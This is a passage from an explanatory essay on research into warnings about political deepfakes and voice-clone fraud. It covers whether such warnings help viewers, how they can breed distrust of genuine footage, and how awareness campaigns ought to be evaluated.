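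Ternovski and colleagues warn against assuming that all information about deepfakes has this effect. They tested an alarming message placed directly above a video, but most people hear a warning days or months before they see anything suspicious. Political deepfakes were also rare in 2020, and people may judge them differently now that they are common. As in most tests of AI warnings, the participants were online volunteers rather than a representative sample.

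Later work suggests that the type of warning matters, although specific warnings have limits too. In *Do content warnings help people spot a deepfake?*, researchers told some viewers that at least one of the videos they were about to see was a deepfake. This raised the share who identified it from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that deepfakes still influenced viewers who had been warned. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that media-literacy warnings had almost no effect in an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands.

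Training people to recognise deepfakes may work better than alarming them. In an article reprinted by the Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) distinguish how well people tell true from false from how inclined they are to call everything false, and an evaluation of such training has to measure both. They note that some of the most widely used interventions against misinformation reduce false beliefs but also increase scepticism.

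Warnings about political deepfakes may also overstate the danger. *Don't Panic Yet* reports that 84% of people in an eight-country survey were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. But WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020 that found little evidence that deepfakes fool voters more than other fake news does. Deepfakes are much better now, so that finding may be out of date. Exaggerated warnings can still affect which policies people support. In another American experiment, an article stressing only the dangers of disinformation made people more supportive of heavily restrictive rules, while a balanced article did not.

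Fraud warnings can avoid most of the spillover by telling people to call a relative back or ask for a secret word, since neither requires them to judge whether a voice sounds real. These checks distinguish real calls from fake ones however good the cloning is. Warnings about political videos could similarly tell people to look for the full recording from a broadcaster they trust. A poster warning that "you can't believe your eyes" gives them no such check and would probably make them doubt genuine footage too.

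None of the four measures required by the US Senate's awareness bill tests whether people still believe genuine material. An evaluator should show participants both real and fake videos. If belief in the real ones fell as much as belief in the fakes, the campaign would have taught general distrust, even if it reached many people and they liked the materials.
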